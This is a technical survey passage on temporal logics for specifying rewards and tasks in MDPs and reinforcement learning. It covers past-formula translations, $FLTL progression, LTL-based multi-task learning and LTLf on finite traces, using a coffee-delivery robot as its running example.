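| 7 | {o} | true | false | 0 |
| 8, 9 | {} | true | false | 0 |
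| 10 | {c} | true | false | 0 |
| 11, 12 | {} | true | true | 0 |
| 13 | {o} | true | true | 5 |

Two Boolean variables have four combinations of values, but $t_2$ is never true while $t_1$ is false, so only three occur. These correspond roughly to the three states of the DFA for the coffee errand: no coffee yet, coffee to deliver, and coffee delivered. Unlike in the DFA, a new coffee takes the robot from the third state back to the second, because this list rewards every delivery.

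The 1997 paper gives the corresponding rule for H as H p = p ∧ Y H p. Under the paper's own definition of Y, the right-hand side is false at step 0, so the rule wrongly makes H p false at every step. Replacing H p with ¬O¬p before the translation avoids the problem.

There are at most as many temporal variables as temporal operators in the formulas. The 1997 method also covers actions whose effects depend on history, because the trees for the transition probabilities can test temporal variables just as the reward tree can.

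### Listing the states instead

The 1996 method lists the states of the new MDP one by one and is designed to keep the list as short as possible. As Thiébaux and colleagues explain, it relies on an operation called regression, which takes a formula and the current label and returns what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. For ¬o S c, the result is "true" if the current label is {c} and "false" if it is {o}. If the label is {}, the result is the formula itself, because the coffee must already have been waiting for delivery.

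In the simple version of the method, each new state carries all the subformulas that are true of the run so far, and regression determines which ones its successors carry. This produces many more states than necessary. A second version first uses repeated regression to find, for every original state, which subformulas could still affect a reward. Suppose the hazard is a stairwell, and a robot that falls in can never get out. The robot can then earn nothing more, whether or not it had coffee when it fell. The second version therefore creates a single state for the bottom of the stairs, while the 1997 method keeps $t_1$ and $t_2$ there as everywhere else.

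In the worst case, the memory this preliminary step needs and the number of passes it makes over the states both grow exponentially with the length of the formulas. Listing the states is also a problem when variables describe the process, since 30 Boolean variables give over a billion states. Sometimes even the smallest equivalent MDP is large. For example, a reward for being at the office exactly ten steps after a coffee requires a record of whether c held at each of the last ten steps, which can create up to 1,024 versions of every original state.

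The 1997 translation is quick and leaves the planning algorithm to determine which parts of the past are relevant. Bacchus and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather, any delivery attempt may be too risky to be worthwhile. A tree-based algorithm can detect this while it computes the policy, and from then on ignore the time of the order in bad-weather states. The 1996 method fixes its record of the past before planning starts, so it has to keep whatever could affect the reward under any policy, including poor ones.

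The drawback of the 1997 method is that it often adds more variables than it needs. In the robot's letters, the paper's worked example is O(b S (c ∨ Y o)), and the method gives it three temporal variables. But b S (c ∨ Y o) is true at any step where c ∨ Y o is true, so the whole formula is equivalent to O(c ∨ Y o), which needs only two.

The planner cannot always ignore the extra history either. Bacchus and colleagues consider a reward for reaching a goal exactly $n$ steps after some event, and an action that is likely to reach the goal at an unpredictable time within the next $n$ steps. To decide when to take the action, the agent may need to know at exactly which of the last $n$ steps the event occurred. The decision tree for such a policy can be exponentially large in $n$.

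Bacchus and colleagues expected each method to do better in some domains, but neither of their papers reports an implementation. Thiébaux and colleagues later implemented both methods and compared them experimentally. They found that the second version of the 1996 method does not always produce the smallest MDP when several formulas carry rewards. For example, given (Y c : 1) and (Y b : 1), it uses separate states for a robot that has just left the coffee machine and one that has just left the charger, even if both are now in the same cell and receive the same reward.

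## 2002 to 2006: rewards attached to formulas about the future

A planner may not have time to list every state of an MDP. Some search methods therefore start at the initial state and construct further states only as they explore. If the planner has to stop early, it uses the best policy found so far.

The translations from the 1990s do not suit such a search. The second version of the 1996 method examines every state before planning starts, so the search saves nothing. The 1997 method adds the same temporal variables to every state, which greatly increases the number of states to construct. In *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney (2002) wanted a translation that builds each state when the search reaches it. They found no good way to do this with formulas about the past, so they used formulas about the future.

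### A symbol for "reward now"

Their logic, \$FLTL, adds a symbol \$ to LTL, meaning "the agent receives the reward now". Its temporal operators are X and W (weak until), and G φ is shorthand for φ W false. Two of the paper's examples, in the robot's letters, are:

- ¬c W (c ∧ \$), which rewards only the first coffee
- G(c → X(¬o W (o ∧ \$))), which rewards the first office visit after each coffee

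The equivalent past formulas are c ∧ ¬Y O c and o ∧ Y(¬o S c). Thiébaux and colleagues think some rewards are more natural to express with past formulas and others with future formulas. For example, giving children dessert because they have been good all day suits a past formula, while promising them a film if they tidy their room suits a future one.

As an ordinary condition, G(c → \$) also allows a reward at every step, whether or not there is coffee. The definition prevents this by making rewards as rare as possible. A partial run earns a reward only if every allocation of rewards that makes the formula true on all traces includes a reward at that point. The logic omits F and ¬\$ because specifying when to give rewards doesn't require saying that a reward will eventually come or must not come.

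A designer can still write formulas that make no sense as rewards. X o → \$ requires a reward now if the robot will be at the office at the next step, which is not yet known. G(c → \$) ∨ G(¬c → \$) requires a reward either for every step with a coffee pick-up or for every step without one, but does not specify which. The first mistake is impossible with past formulas. Gretton, in *A More Expressive Behavioral Logic for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, gives a grammar that generates only well-behaved formulas, and proves that these, like past formulas, cannot express counting in cycles. He also proposes a stronger logic that can express it, using several numbered reward symbols.

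### Progression, step by step

Progression rewrites a formula after each step into what remains to be satisfied. Fahiem Bacchus and Kabanza had already used it in a planner called TLPlan, to discard plans as soon as they broke a rule. For a label $\sigma_i$, the rules are:

- $\text{prog}(\sigma_i, p)$ is true if $p \in \sigma_i$ and false otherwise
- $\text{prog}(\sigma_i, X\varphi) = \varphi$
- $\text{prog}(\sigma_i, \varphi\ U\ \psi) = \text{prog}(\sigma_i, \psi) \lor (\text{prog}(\sigma_i, \varphi) \land \varphi\ U\ \psi)$
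- $\text{prog}(\sigma_i, F\varphi) = \text{prog}(\sigma_i, \varphi) \lor F\varphi$
- $\text{prog}(\sigma_i, G\varphi) = \text{prog}(\sigma_i, \varphi) \land G\varphi$

For "not", "and" and "or", the algorithm progresses each part and recombines the results. The rule for U uses the fact that φ U ψ is true exactly when either ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next step. In general, a trace satisfies φ at step $i$ exactly when it satisfies $\text{prog}(\sigma_i, \varphi)$ at step $i+1$.

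Suppose the office is two moves from the coffee machine, and the robot's task is F(c ∧ X F o), which means "pick up coffee, then visit the office at some later step".

| Step | Label | Formula before the step | Result of the rules | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | F(c ∧ X F o) | (false ∧ F o) ∨ F(c ∧ X F o) | F(c ∧ X F o) |
| 1 | {c} | F(c ∧ X F o) | (true ∧ F o) ∨ F(c ∧ X F o) | F o |
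| 2 | {} | F o | false ∨ F o | F o |
| 3 | {o} | F o | true ∨ F o | true |

Most of the simplifications only remove "true" and "false". Step 1 also uses the fact that F(c ∧ X F o) implies F o, so the "or" of the two is equivalent to F o. Without this simplification, the formula would still become true at step 3, but the planner would treat F o and the longer formula as different records of the past. Recognising every such equivalence is as hard as proving theorems in LTL, so Thiébaux and colleagues use quick simplifications that miss some.

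Weak simplification can also delay a verdict. After a state where h holds, G(¬h ∨ (X b ∧ X ¬b)) progresses to b ∧ ¬b ∧ G(¬h ∨ (X b ∧ X ¬b)). If the program does not simplify b ∧ ¬b to false, the formula does not become false until the next step.

To decide whether to give a reward, the algorithm first progresses the formula with \$ set to false. If the result is false, the formula can only hold if the agent receives the reward, so the algorithm gives the reward and progresses the formula again with \$ set to true. For example, a step without coffee leaves the formula ¬c W (c ∧ \$) unchanged, and the robot receives nothing. At the first coffee, progressing the formula with \$ set to false yields false, so the robot receives the reward. Progressing it again with \$ set to true yields true, so the formula gives no further rewards.

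For X o → \$, the algorithm first tries giving no reward. This leaves ¬o as the formula for the next state, so the algorithm withholds the reward. If the robot then reaches the office, the formula becomes false whether or not the robot receives a reward. The algorithm stops and shows the designer the sequence of states that caused the problem, without revising its earlier decision.

### Blind minimality

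Each state of the new MDP pairs an environment state with the remaining reward formulas. Two histories lead to the same new state if they end in the same environment state and leave equivalent formulas.

Progression can produce a larger MDP than necessary. At the bottom of the inescapable stairwell, a robot with coffee to deliver still has ¬o W (o ∧ \$) among its formulas, while one without coffee does not, so progression creates two states where one would be enough. To merge them, the planner would have to explore what can happen after a fall, perhaps many steps ahead.

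Thiébaux and colleagues call an MDP blind minimal if all its states are reachable and no two states with the same environment state give the same rewards on every continuation, including those the environment does not allow. True minimality compares only the continuations that the environment allows. They proved that progression yields a blind-minimal MDP if the program recognises all equivalent formulas. In the best case, the second version of the 1996 method produces an MDP exponentially smaller than the blind-minimal one, but it has to do all its preprocessing first.

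### The comparison in NMRDPP

Thiébaux and colleagues built the planner NMRDPP to find out whether the preprocessing is worthwhile. It implements progression, both versions of the 1996 method, the 1997 method, and a variant of the 1997 method that first determines which states are reachable. They varied how structured and how random the environment was, the type of reward, the wording of the formulas, and whether the rewarded events were possible or worth pursuing.

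The environment's structure and randomness rarely affected which method was fastest. The type of reward mattered more. These results come from four artificial environments with up to 12 propositions. "1996" means the second version, and $n$ is the number of propositions.

| What earns the reward | Growth of the smallest MDP | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| all propositions true together for the first time | constant factor | 1997 with reachability | 1996 |
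| the propositions true one after another from the start | proportional to $n$ | progression | 1997 |
| one proposition true, then the next one in the list | polynomial in $n$ | 1997 | progression |
| all propositions true $n$ steps ago | proportional to $2^n$ | 1997 | 1996 |

The 1997 method was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory, as it did in the last row for larger $n$. Progression did well on long sequences because it processes events one at a time, in order, whereas the methods for past formulas break a sequence into subformulas and must then recover the order. Progression also worked well with many rewards of equal value. In one test its MDP was never more than three times the size of the original process, while the 1996 method's MDP grew in proportion to the number of rewards.

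In another test, the robot earned a reward for reaching a goal a fixed number of steps after a trigger, such as being at the office exactly five steps after picking up coffee. If the robot can never pick up coffee, progression leaves the formula unchanged and adds no states. If it can pick up coffee but never reach the office, progression creates states to track each pick-up for five steps, and the methods for past formulas do better. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore recommend progression when the trigger is unlikely or hard to achieve, and the 1997 method when the goal is.

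They ruled out the simple version of the 1996 method, which often took about ten times as long as the second version. They also advised keeping formulas short, because rewriting "$n$ steps ago, all the propositions were true" with a separate "$n$ steps ago" for each proposition slowed every method down.

A less artificial test gave a reward of 50 for each passenger a lift delivered. The harder variant added smaller rewards for services such as non-stop travel. Progression was the fastest method in the harder variant, and also in the simple variant once the problems were large enough. However, the planner could handle only very small problems in the harder variant. A specialised planner for problems without randomness had solved instances with 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds, on a much slower computer.

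NMRDPP also entered the first international probabilistic planning competition, in 2004, where it came second in the track that allowed hand-written knowledge about the problems. This knowledge was written as formulas without \$, which the planner progressed alongside the rewards to discard bad actions. With these formulas, it reached the goal in every run of the six goal-based problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes, none of which it could solve without them. It also came second on a set of problems from other domains without using such formulas. None of the competition's rewards depended on history, so the results are better evidence about using progression to prune a search than about \$FLTL.

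### Remaining formulas as subtasks

A learning agent can also use progression, because it requires only the current label, not the transition probabilities. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) used it to teach one agent many tasks at once. Each task is a co-safe formula, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true.

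The method first progresses every task through every possible label, then does the same with the results until no new formulas appear. From F(c ∧ F o) and F(b ∧ F o), "coffee, then office" and "charger, then office", it extracts one new formula, F o. The agent then learns a separate set of values $Q_\psi(s,a)$ for each formula $\psi$. These estimate the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, if $\psi$ is the task. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent progresses $\psi$ through the label of $s'$ to get $\psi'$, and updates

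$$Q_\psi(s,a) \leftarrow Q_\psi(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\psi'}(s',a') - Q_\psi(s,a)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $r$ is 1 if $\psi'$ is true and 0 otherwise. If $\psi'$ is true or false, or the agent has reached a dead end, there is nothing left to earn and the term with $\gamma$ disappears.

The agent updates the values for all the formulas after every move, whichever task it is working on, so a robot practising the charger task also learns to get from the coffee machine to the office. If the office is three moves from the coffee machine and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the best value for F o at the machine is 0.9² = 0.81. When the robot steps onto the coffee cell, the update moves its value for F(c ∧ F o) towards 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

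Older hierarchical reinforcement learning methods also split tasks into parts, but they learn each part separately. Suppose one coffee machine is two moves from the robot and nine from the office, and another is four moves from the robot and three from the office. A skill trained only to get coffee quickly will choose the nearer machine, so the whole trip takes eleven moves instead of seven. The 2018 method can learn the shorter route because its update for F(c ∧ F o) uses the value of F o at each machine. With a table of values, it provably converges to an optimal policy for every task. The number of extracted formulas can grow exponentially with the length of the tasks, but this did not happen in the experiments.

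The experiments used grids modelled on Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials and makes things from them. There were ten tasks, five random maps, and five "adversarial" maps chosen from 1,000 because learning the parts separately worked especially poorly on them. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared their method with three others, training each for 100,000 steps, three times per map. One gave each task its own neural network, which received the state and the remaining formula, and shared nothing between tasks. The other two were hierarchical, and one of them used the formula to rule out irrelevant skills.

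In the first experiment, each task was a fixed sequence, such as the four steps for making a bed. The new method learned values for 27 formulas and reached the optimal policy on all ten tasks. The better hierarchical method learned only eight skills and converged to worse policies, especially on the adversarial maps. The second experiment removed unnecessary ordering from the tasks, so the agent could, for instance, collect grass before or after wood. This raised the best achievable reward by 8%, and the new method again achieved that maximum.

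The third experiment required the agent to be in a shelter at night. The equivalent for the robot is replacing F o with ¬h U (o ∧ ¬h), which forbids hazards up to and including the moment of success. These tasks were harder for all the methods, but the new one still performed best. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave open whether it would also beat hierarchical methods in more complex environments. The adversarial maps show how badly hierarchical methods can perform rather than how they usually perform, but the new method's advantage on random maps does not depend on the choice of adversarial maps.

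Later work replaced the separate sets of values with a single network. LTL2Action, a 2021 method, feeds the remaining formula into a neural network as a graph. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* still adds the remaining formula to the agent's state, but also learns the labelling function.

Rewarding an agent when its formula becomes true works only for co-safe formulas. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) points out this limit in LTL2Action. For instance, G F b always progresses to an equivalent formula, whether or not the robot is at its charger, so it never becomes true. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a collection of benchmarks with six multi-task methods, lists LTL2Action as the only one of the six that does not support tasks without an end.

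In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) avoid progression because a single remaining formula doesn't show how the agent satisfied the earlier parts. If the task is F c ∨ F b, progression returns "true" whether the robot went to the coffee machine or the charger. Their algorithm instead labels every subformula true, false or open at every step, so reaching the coffee machine makes F c true and leaves F b open. They suggest rewarding an agent for combinations of values it has not produced before, to encourage different solutions, but report no learning experiments. Their runs are finite, so the algorithm has to change every remaining "open" to true or false at the last step.

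## 2013 to 2014: the same formulas read on runs that end

A coffee errand and a training episode both end, but LTL's truth conditions apply only to infinite traces. Some proofs about infinite traces do not hold for finite ones, but Campbell and Greenberg (2021) write in *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* that the prevailing view for nearly thirty years after Pnueli's paper was that they did.

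Planners and designers of business processes were already using LTL formulas on finite traces when De Giacomo and Vardi examined what the formulas mean there in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), calling the logic LTLf. In a later talk, *From Infinite to Finite Traces and Back*, De Giacomo explained that LTLf became popular in AI because an agent typically receives a goal, works out how to achieve it and carries out the plan, and each of these phases is finite.

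### Two changed conditions

LTLf has the same syntax as LTL. A finite trace has at least one label, and its steps run from 0 to a last step $n$. The table compares the truth conditions at step $i$, with the changes in bold.

| Formula | LTL | LTLf |
|---|---|---|
| p | $p \in \sigma_i$ | the same |
| ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ | the usual meaning | the same |
| X φ | φ is true at $i+1$ | **$i < n$** and φ is true at $i+1$ |
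| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some $j \ge i$, and φ at every step from $i$ to $j-1$ | ψ is true at some $j$ with $i \le j$ **$\le n$**, and φ at every step from $i$ to $j-1$ |

The other operators are shorthand as before, so they change along with U. F o now means that the robot reaches the office before the run is over, and G ¬h means that it enters no hazard up to and including the last step. (The 2013 paper's informal explanation of U swaps the two formulas, but its formal condition is the one in the table.)

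### Strong and weak next

At the last step, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step. Even X true is false there. De Giacomo and Vardi use this to define a proposition for the end of the run:

$$\text{last} = \neg X\,\text{true}$$

It is true at step $n$ and nowhere else. On an infinite trace it is never true.

Negation also stops commuting with X. On a run with a single label, {o}, X b is false because there is no second step, so ¬X b is true. But X ¬b is also false, because it requires a second step at which the robot is away from the charger. Negation doesn't commute with the past operator Y at step 0 either, because there is no previous step.

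A designer often wants to say something about the next step only if there is one. Weak next, written N here, does this:

$$N\varphi = \neg X \neg\varphi = \text{last} \lor X\varphi$$

The ordinary X is then called strong next. Many papers write strong next as an empty circle and weak next as a filled one. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, uses an X with a superscript s or w. The table shows whether four formulas hold at step 0 of three short runs.

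| Run | X b | X ¬b | ¬X b | N b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {o} | false | false | true | true |
| {o}, {b} | true | false | false | true |
| {o}, {} | false | true | true | false |

A formula can use both operators. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) has an example that becomes X(o → N b) in the robot's letters. If the run stops after one label, the formula is false, because X requires a second. If the second label contains o, the run may stop there, but if it continues, the robot must be at the charger at the third step.

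Their paper is about monitoring a process while it runs. It distinguishes four verdicts, which combine the formula's truth value if the run stopped now with whether later steps could change that value. After one label, X(o → N b) is temporarily false. If the second label contains o, the formula becomes temporarily true. The third label then makes it permanently true if it contains b, and permanently false otherwise.

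Familiar rewriting rules need care too. On infinite traces, G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ X G φ. On finite traces, this rule would make G φ false at the last step, therefore also at the step before, and so on back to the start. The 1997 rule for H had the same fault at the other end of the trace. The correct rules are

$$G\varphi = \varphi \land N G\varphi \qquad F\varphi = \varphi \lor X F\varphi.$$

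F needs the strong next because a run that ends without φ ever holding does not satisfy F φ. Moving a negation inwards turns ¬X φ into N ¬φ, not X ¬φ.

### Recurrence and persistence disappear

On an infinite trace, G F b requires the robot to return to its charger again and again, and F G b requires it to eventually stay there forever. On a finite trace, both mean only that the robot is at the charger at the last step.

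To see why for G F b, look at step $n$. F b must be true there, and the only step left at which b could be true is $n$ itself. Conversely, if b is true at step $n$, then F b is true at every step, since every step has $n$ ahead of it or is $n$. For F G b, there must be some step from which b stays true until the end, and that stretch includes step $n$. Conversely, if b is true at step $n$, then G b is true there, which is enough for F G b. So

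$$G F b = F G b = F(\text{last} \land b).$$

On a finite run, G F b and F G b both require only that b hold at the final step, and so do formulas with more alternations, such as G F G b. If b means that a robot is at its charger, a robot that recharges fifty times in a shift but finishes in the corridor violates these formulas, while one that reaches its charger only at the final step satisfies them.

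Other distinctions also disappear on finite traces. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, give two formulas that are equivalent only on finite traces. In the robot's letters, they are F G(o ∨ b) and F G o ∨ F G b. A robot that moves between the office and the charger forever, with no steps elsewhere, satisfies the first but not the second. On a finite trace, both are true exactly when the robot ends at one of the two places.

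A designer who wants regular recharging on a finite run has to specify how often. For example, G(b ∨ N b ∨ N N b) requires the robot to be at its charger at least once in any three consecutive steps, but allows the run to end before the next visit is due. With X in place of N, the formula would also require the robot to be at the charger at the last step.

The response formula G(c → F o) works better on finite runs, where it requires every coffee pick-up to lead to an office visit before the run ends. A DFA can check it with two states, an accepting one for "no coffee waiting" and a non-accepting one for "coffee waiting". The verdict is temporarily true when no coffee is waiting and temporarily false when one is. It never becomes permanent, because another coffee or office visit could always change it. No finite prefix settles this formula in LTL, but in LTLf it is either true or false at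 whatever step the run stops, so the answer can depend on who decides when to stop.

### An alternation that cannot end

Indirect combinations of F and G can still mean very different things on finite and infinite traces. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, give a formula that some infinite traces satisfy but no finite trace does. With office and charger as the two places, it is

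$$F o \land G(o \to F b) \land G(b \to F o) \land G(\neg o \lor \neg b).$$

The robot must reach the office at some point. Every office visit must be followed later by a charger visit, and every charger visit by an office visit. The robot must never be at both places at once. The infinite trace {o}, {b}, {o}, {b}, … satisfies all four requirements.

Suppose a finite trace satisfied them. F o requires the robot to be at the office at least once, so there is a last step at which it is at either the office or the charger. If it is at the office at that step, F b must be true there. The robot is at neither place afterwards, so it must also be at the charger at that same step, which the fourth part forbids. If it is at the charger, the same argument applies with the places exchanged.

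Without the fourth part, a finite run could satisfy the formula only if o and b were both true at some step. If a designer used just the first three parts for a robot that patrols between two rooms, the task would be impossible on any shift that ends, because the robot can't be in both rooms at once.

### Padding a finite run

Why had so many people used LTL tools on finite traces without noticing such problems? The 2014 paper traces part of the answer to work on business processes by Wil van der Aalst and Maja Pesic, who in 2006 added an invisible "end" activity to each process. Once it occurs, it repeats for ever and nothing else happens. A finite trace {c}, {o} then becomes the infinite trace

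$$\{c\},\ \{o\},\ \{\text{end}\},\ \{\text{end}\},\ \{\text{end}\},\ \dots$$

and any LTL tool can process it. Three LTL conditions describe such padded traces: F end, G(end → X end), and G(end → ¬p) for every other proposition p.

Padding alone doesn't preserve the meaning of every formula. The formula has to change as well, so that it ignores what happens in the padding. De Giacomo and colleagues use a translation $f$ that leaves propositions, "not" and "and" alone and changes the temporal operators:

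- $f(X\varphi) = X(f(\varphi) \land \neg\text{end})$
- $f(\varphi\ U\ \psi) = f(\varphi)\ U\ (f(\psi) \land \neg\text{end})$
- $f(F\varphi) = F(f(\varphi) \land \neg\text{end})$
- $f(G\varphi) = G(f(\varphi) \lor \text{end})$
- $f(N\varphi) = X(f(\varphi) \lor \text{end})$

A finite trace satisfies φ in LTLf exactly when the padded trace satisfies $f(\varphi)$ in LTL.

For some formulas the translation is unnecessary. The 2014 paper calls a formula insensitive to infiniteness if every finite trace satisfies it exactly when the padded trace satisfies the same formula, unchanged. To test φ, one checks that the following is true on every infinite trace:

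$$(\text{the three conditions on end}) \to (\varphi \leftrightarrow f(\varphi)).$$

This is an ordinary LTL formula, so existing LTL software can run the test.

G ¬h passes because h is false throughout the padding. G b fails. A run spent entirely at the charger satisfies it, but the padded trace doesn't, because b is false in the padding. F b passes, but F ¬b fails because the padding adds a step without b even if the robot never left its charger.

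Combining insensitive formulas with "not", "and" and "or" always gives another insensitive formula. Artale and colleagues point out that putting a temporal operator in front of an insensitive formula may give one that is not insensitive. For example, F b is insensitive but G F b is not, because a finite run that ends at the charger satisfies G F b and its padded version violates it.

A formula can pass the test and still behave differently on finite and infinite traces. The test compares each finite trace only with its own padded version. The alternation formula from the last section passes because neither finite traces nor their padded versions satisfy it. Infinite traces that alternate endlessly between office and charger do satisfy it, but the test doesn't cover them because they aren't padded versions of any finite trace.

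Another way to pad a trace is to repeat its last label for ever. The 2014 paper suggests that this suits propositions describing the state of the world, whereas padding with "end" suits propositions that stand for actions. In the robot example, c stands for an action, so repeating {c} would have the robot pick up coffee for ever. The letter b describes a state, and repeating {b} leaves the robot parked at its charger. G b and G F b then keep their finite-trace truth values, but X b changes from false to true at the original last step.

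### The Declare patterns

Declare is a language for describing business processes by rules instead of flowcharts. People may do the tasks in a process in any order that breaks no rule. Declare's designers were inspired by a 1999 catalogue of patterns for LTL on infinite traces, but business processes end, so the rules are LTLf formulas.

The patterns fall into four families: existence, choice, relation and negation. The 2020 monitoring paper illustrates them with a ticket booking. A customer may pay at most once. Payment must lead to a ticket, and a ticket requires an earlier payment. A customer who pays must accept the booking company's regulations, before or after paying. A customer cannot both get the ticket and cancel the registration.

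De Giacomo and colleagues tested 18 patterns with NuSMV, a model checker that can check whether an LTL formula is always true, and report that all but one are insensitive to infiniteness. The table lists eight of the patterns, written in the robot's letters. Its last column shows the result of applying the definition to the formulas as written here.

| Pattern | Formula | Meaning | Insensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
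| absence 2 | ¬F(c ∧ X F c) | the robot picks up coffee at most once | yes |
| responded existence | F c → F o | a run with a coffee also has an office visit, before or after | yes |
| response | G(c → F o) | every coffee leads to an office visit | yes |
| precedence | ¬o W c | no office visit before the first coffee | yes |
| chain response | G(c → X o) | the robot is at the office one step after every coffee | yes |
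| not coexistence | ¬(F h ∧ F o) | no run has both a hazard and an office visit | yes |
| negation chain succession | G(o → X ¬h) | the robot never goes straight from the office into a hazard | no |
| alternate precedence | (¬o W c) ∧ G(o → X(¬o W c)) | every office visit needs a new coffee | no |

The paper reports one exception, negation chain succession. On an infinite trace, G(o → X ¬h) only forbids a hazard right after the office. On a finite trace, it also forbids the run from ending at the office, because X ¬h requires another step. A robot that delivers its coffee and stops there therefore violates the formula, even if it never went near a hazard. On the padded trace, the next label is {end}, which does not contain h, so the formula is true.

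Rewriting the pattern with weak next fixes it. The new formula, G(o → N ¬h), is equivalent to G(o → ¬X h). It allows the run to end at the office and still forbids a hazard at the next step if the run continues. On infinite traces, it means the same as the original. *Time to Reason* (2026), a paper on learning from data together with LTLf rules, lists the pattern in this form.

The 2014 paper prints the faulty pattern with "if and only if" in place of "implies", but its own counterexample, a run consisting of the first task alone, works only with "implies". With "if and only if", the padded trace violates the formula too, as soon as the padding begins. (The paper's "absence 2" also lacks an X, without which it forbids even a single coffee.)

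Alternate precedence has a similar fault, although the paper marks it as passing. The run {c}, {o} follows the rule, since the only office visit comes after a coffee. But at the last step o is true and X(¬o W c) is false, so the run violates the printed formula, while the padded run satisfies it. Alternate succession contains the same condition and fails on the same run. Replacing the X in that condition with N repairs both patterns. The error may be in the printed table and not in the NuSMV tests, because the code the paper shows for the response pattern differs from the table's formula by an X.

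Even with these corrections, 15 of the 18 patterns pass, which helps to explain why people who used LTL tools on finite traces mostly got correct results. The paper found that most rules describing how actions change the world also pass. It claims that all the constraints in PDDL 3.0, a standard language for planning problems, pass except "always", provided each goal condition requires at least one proposition to be true. It should have excepted "at end" as well, because its formula uses last, which is never true on an infinite trace.

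### Büchi automata stop in the wrong states

Some planning researchers also took a shortcut with automata. In 2006, Stefan Edelkamp proposed building the Büchi automaton for a formula and treating it as a finite automaton, which accepts a run if the run ends in an accepting state. A 2009 paper on a planning competition repeated the idea. De Giacomo and colleagues quote both and use the alternation formula to show why the idea is wrong.

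A Büchi automaton for that formula can wait for the office and the charger in turn, entering an accepting state whenever the robot reaches the charger after an office visit. It rejects any trace with both places in one label. On an infinite trace, entering the accepting state infinitely often means that the robot alternates forever, as the formula requires. But on the finite trace {o}, {b}, the automaton stops in the accepting state even though no office visit follows the charger visit, whereas a correct finite automaton for this formula accepts no trace.

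A Büchi automaton accepts a run only if the run visits accepting states infinitely often, so reaching one once may not complete the task. Reading the automaton as a finite automaton still sometimes gives the correct LTLf result. For example, if b means being at the charger, the two-state Büchi automaton for G F b read this way accepts the runs that end at the charger, as LTLf requires.

The 2014 paper gives an automaton construction that does not use infinite traces. Each state of the automaton is a set of formulas that the rest of the run must satisfy. The construction works like progression but also checks whether the current step is the last. Before the last step, X φ and N φ both require φ to hold at the next step, while at the last step X φ becomes false and N φ becomes true.

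For G(c → F o), the automaton starts with a set containing only that formula. It adds F o when it reads {c} and keeps it until it reads a label containing o. If the run ends with F o still in the set, the automaton rejects, because F o could be satisfied only at a later step. The sets without and with F o correspond to the states "no coffee waiting" and "coffee waiting", respectively.

### What LTLf can express and what it costs

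LTLf can express exactly what first-order logic can express about the steps of a finite trace and their order. For instance, G(c → F o) becomes "for every step $x$ with c, there is a step $y \ge x$ with o". De Giacomo and Vardi take this equivalence from work published in 1980.

LTLf also defines the same sets of traces as the star-free regular expressions. These expressions build sets of traces from single labels using union, concatenation and complement (all traces outside a set), but not the star, which repeats a pattern any number of times. F o corresponds to "any sequence, then a label with o, then any sequence", where "any sequence" is the complement of the empty set. G ¬h corresponds to the complement of the same expression with h in place of o.

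With the star, regular expressions can also describe runs with an even number of steps. LTLf cannot do this, so, like LTL, it cannot count in cycles. The 2013 paper therefore introduces a second logic, LDLf, which allows regular expressions inside the temporal operators.

Deciding whether some finite trace satisfies an LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete, as is the corresponding problem for LTL. The problem can be solved using memory polynomial in the formula's length, but it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory, and every known method can take exponential time. De Giacomo and Vardi show that it is no harder than the LTL problem by translating LTLf formulas into LTL, much as $f$ does. They show that it is PSPACE-hard by turning each planning problem into an LTLf formula that some finite trace satisfies exactly when a plan exists.

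Building a DFA can take more computation. The construction from the 2014 paper gives a nondeterministic finite automaton, whose number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Making it deterministic involves creating a new state for each set of old states that the automaton could be in, which can increase the number of states exponentially again. A nondeterministic automaton with 32 states could produce a DFA with up to $2^{32}$ states, over four billion.

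That is a worst case, and the coffee errand F(c ∧ F o) needs only three states. But pairing an MDP with an automaton, as in the errand, generally requires the automaton to be deterministic, so the same growth can occur in a learning agent's state space.

In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi study a harder task, in which an agent controls some propositions and its environment controls the others. The agent needs a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the environment does. Once the DFA exists, finding a strategy takes time proportional to its number of states. The whole problem is complete for doubly exponential time in both LTLf and LTL. In practice, automata for finite traces are easier to make deterministic, because the textbook method suffices, while good algorithms for Büchi automata have been hard to find.

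## 2013 to 2018: regular expressions inside the logic

LTLf cannot express counting in cycles, although a small automaton can do it. De Giacomo and Vardi list three properties that LTLf cannot express but a one-line regular expression can. In these expressions, a condition such as o or ¬h matches one label, a semicolon puts one pattern after another, + matches either of two patterns, and * repeats a pattern zero or more times.

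| Property | Regular expression |
|---|---|
| the run has an even number of steps | (true; true)* |
| c and o alternate for the whole run, starting with c and ending with o | (c; o)* |
| the robot is at the office at some even-numbered step | (true; true)*; o; true* |

If c and o never appear in the same label, LTLf can express their alternation on every run with at least one step, using the formula c ∧ G(c → X o) ∧ G(o → N c). De Giacomo and Vardi allow c and o to appear in the same label, which puts alternation beyond LTLf. Among runs where every label is {c, o}, the expression (c; o)* matches exactly those of even length, and no LTLf formula is true of exactly those runs.

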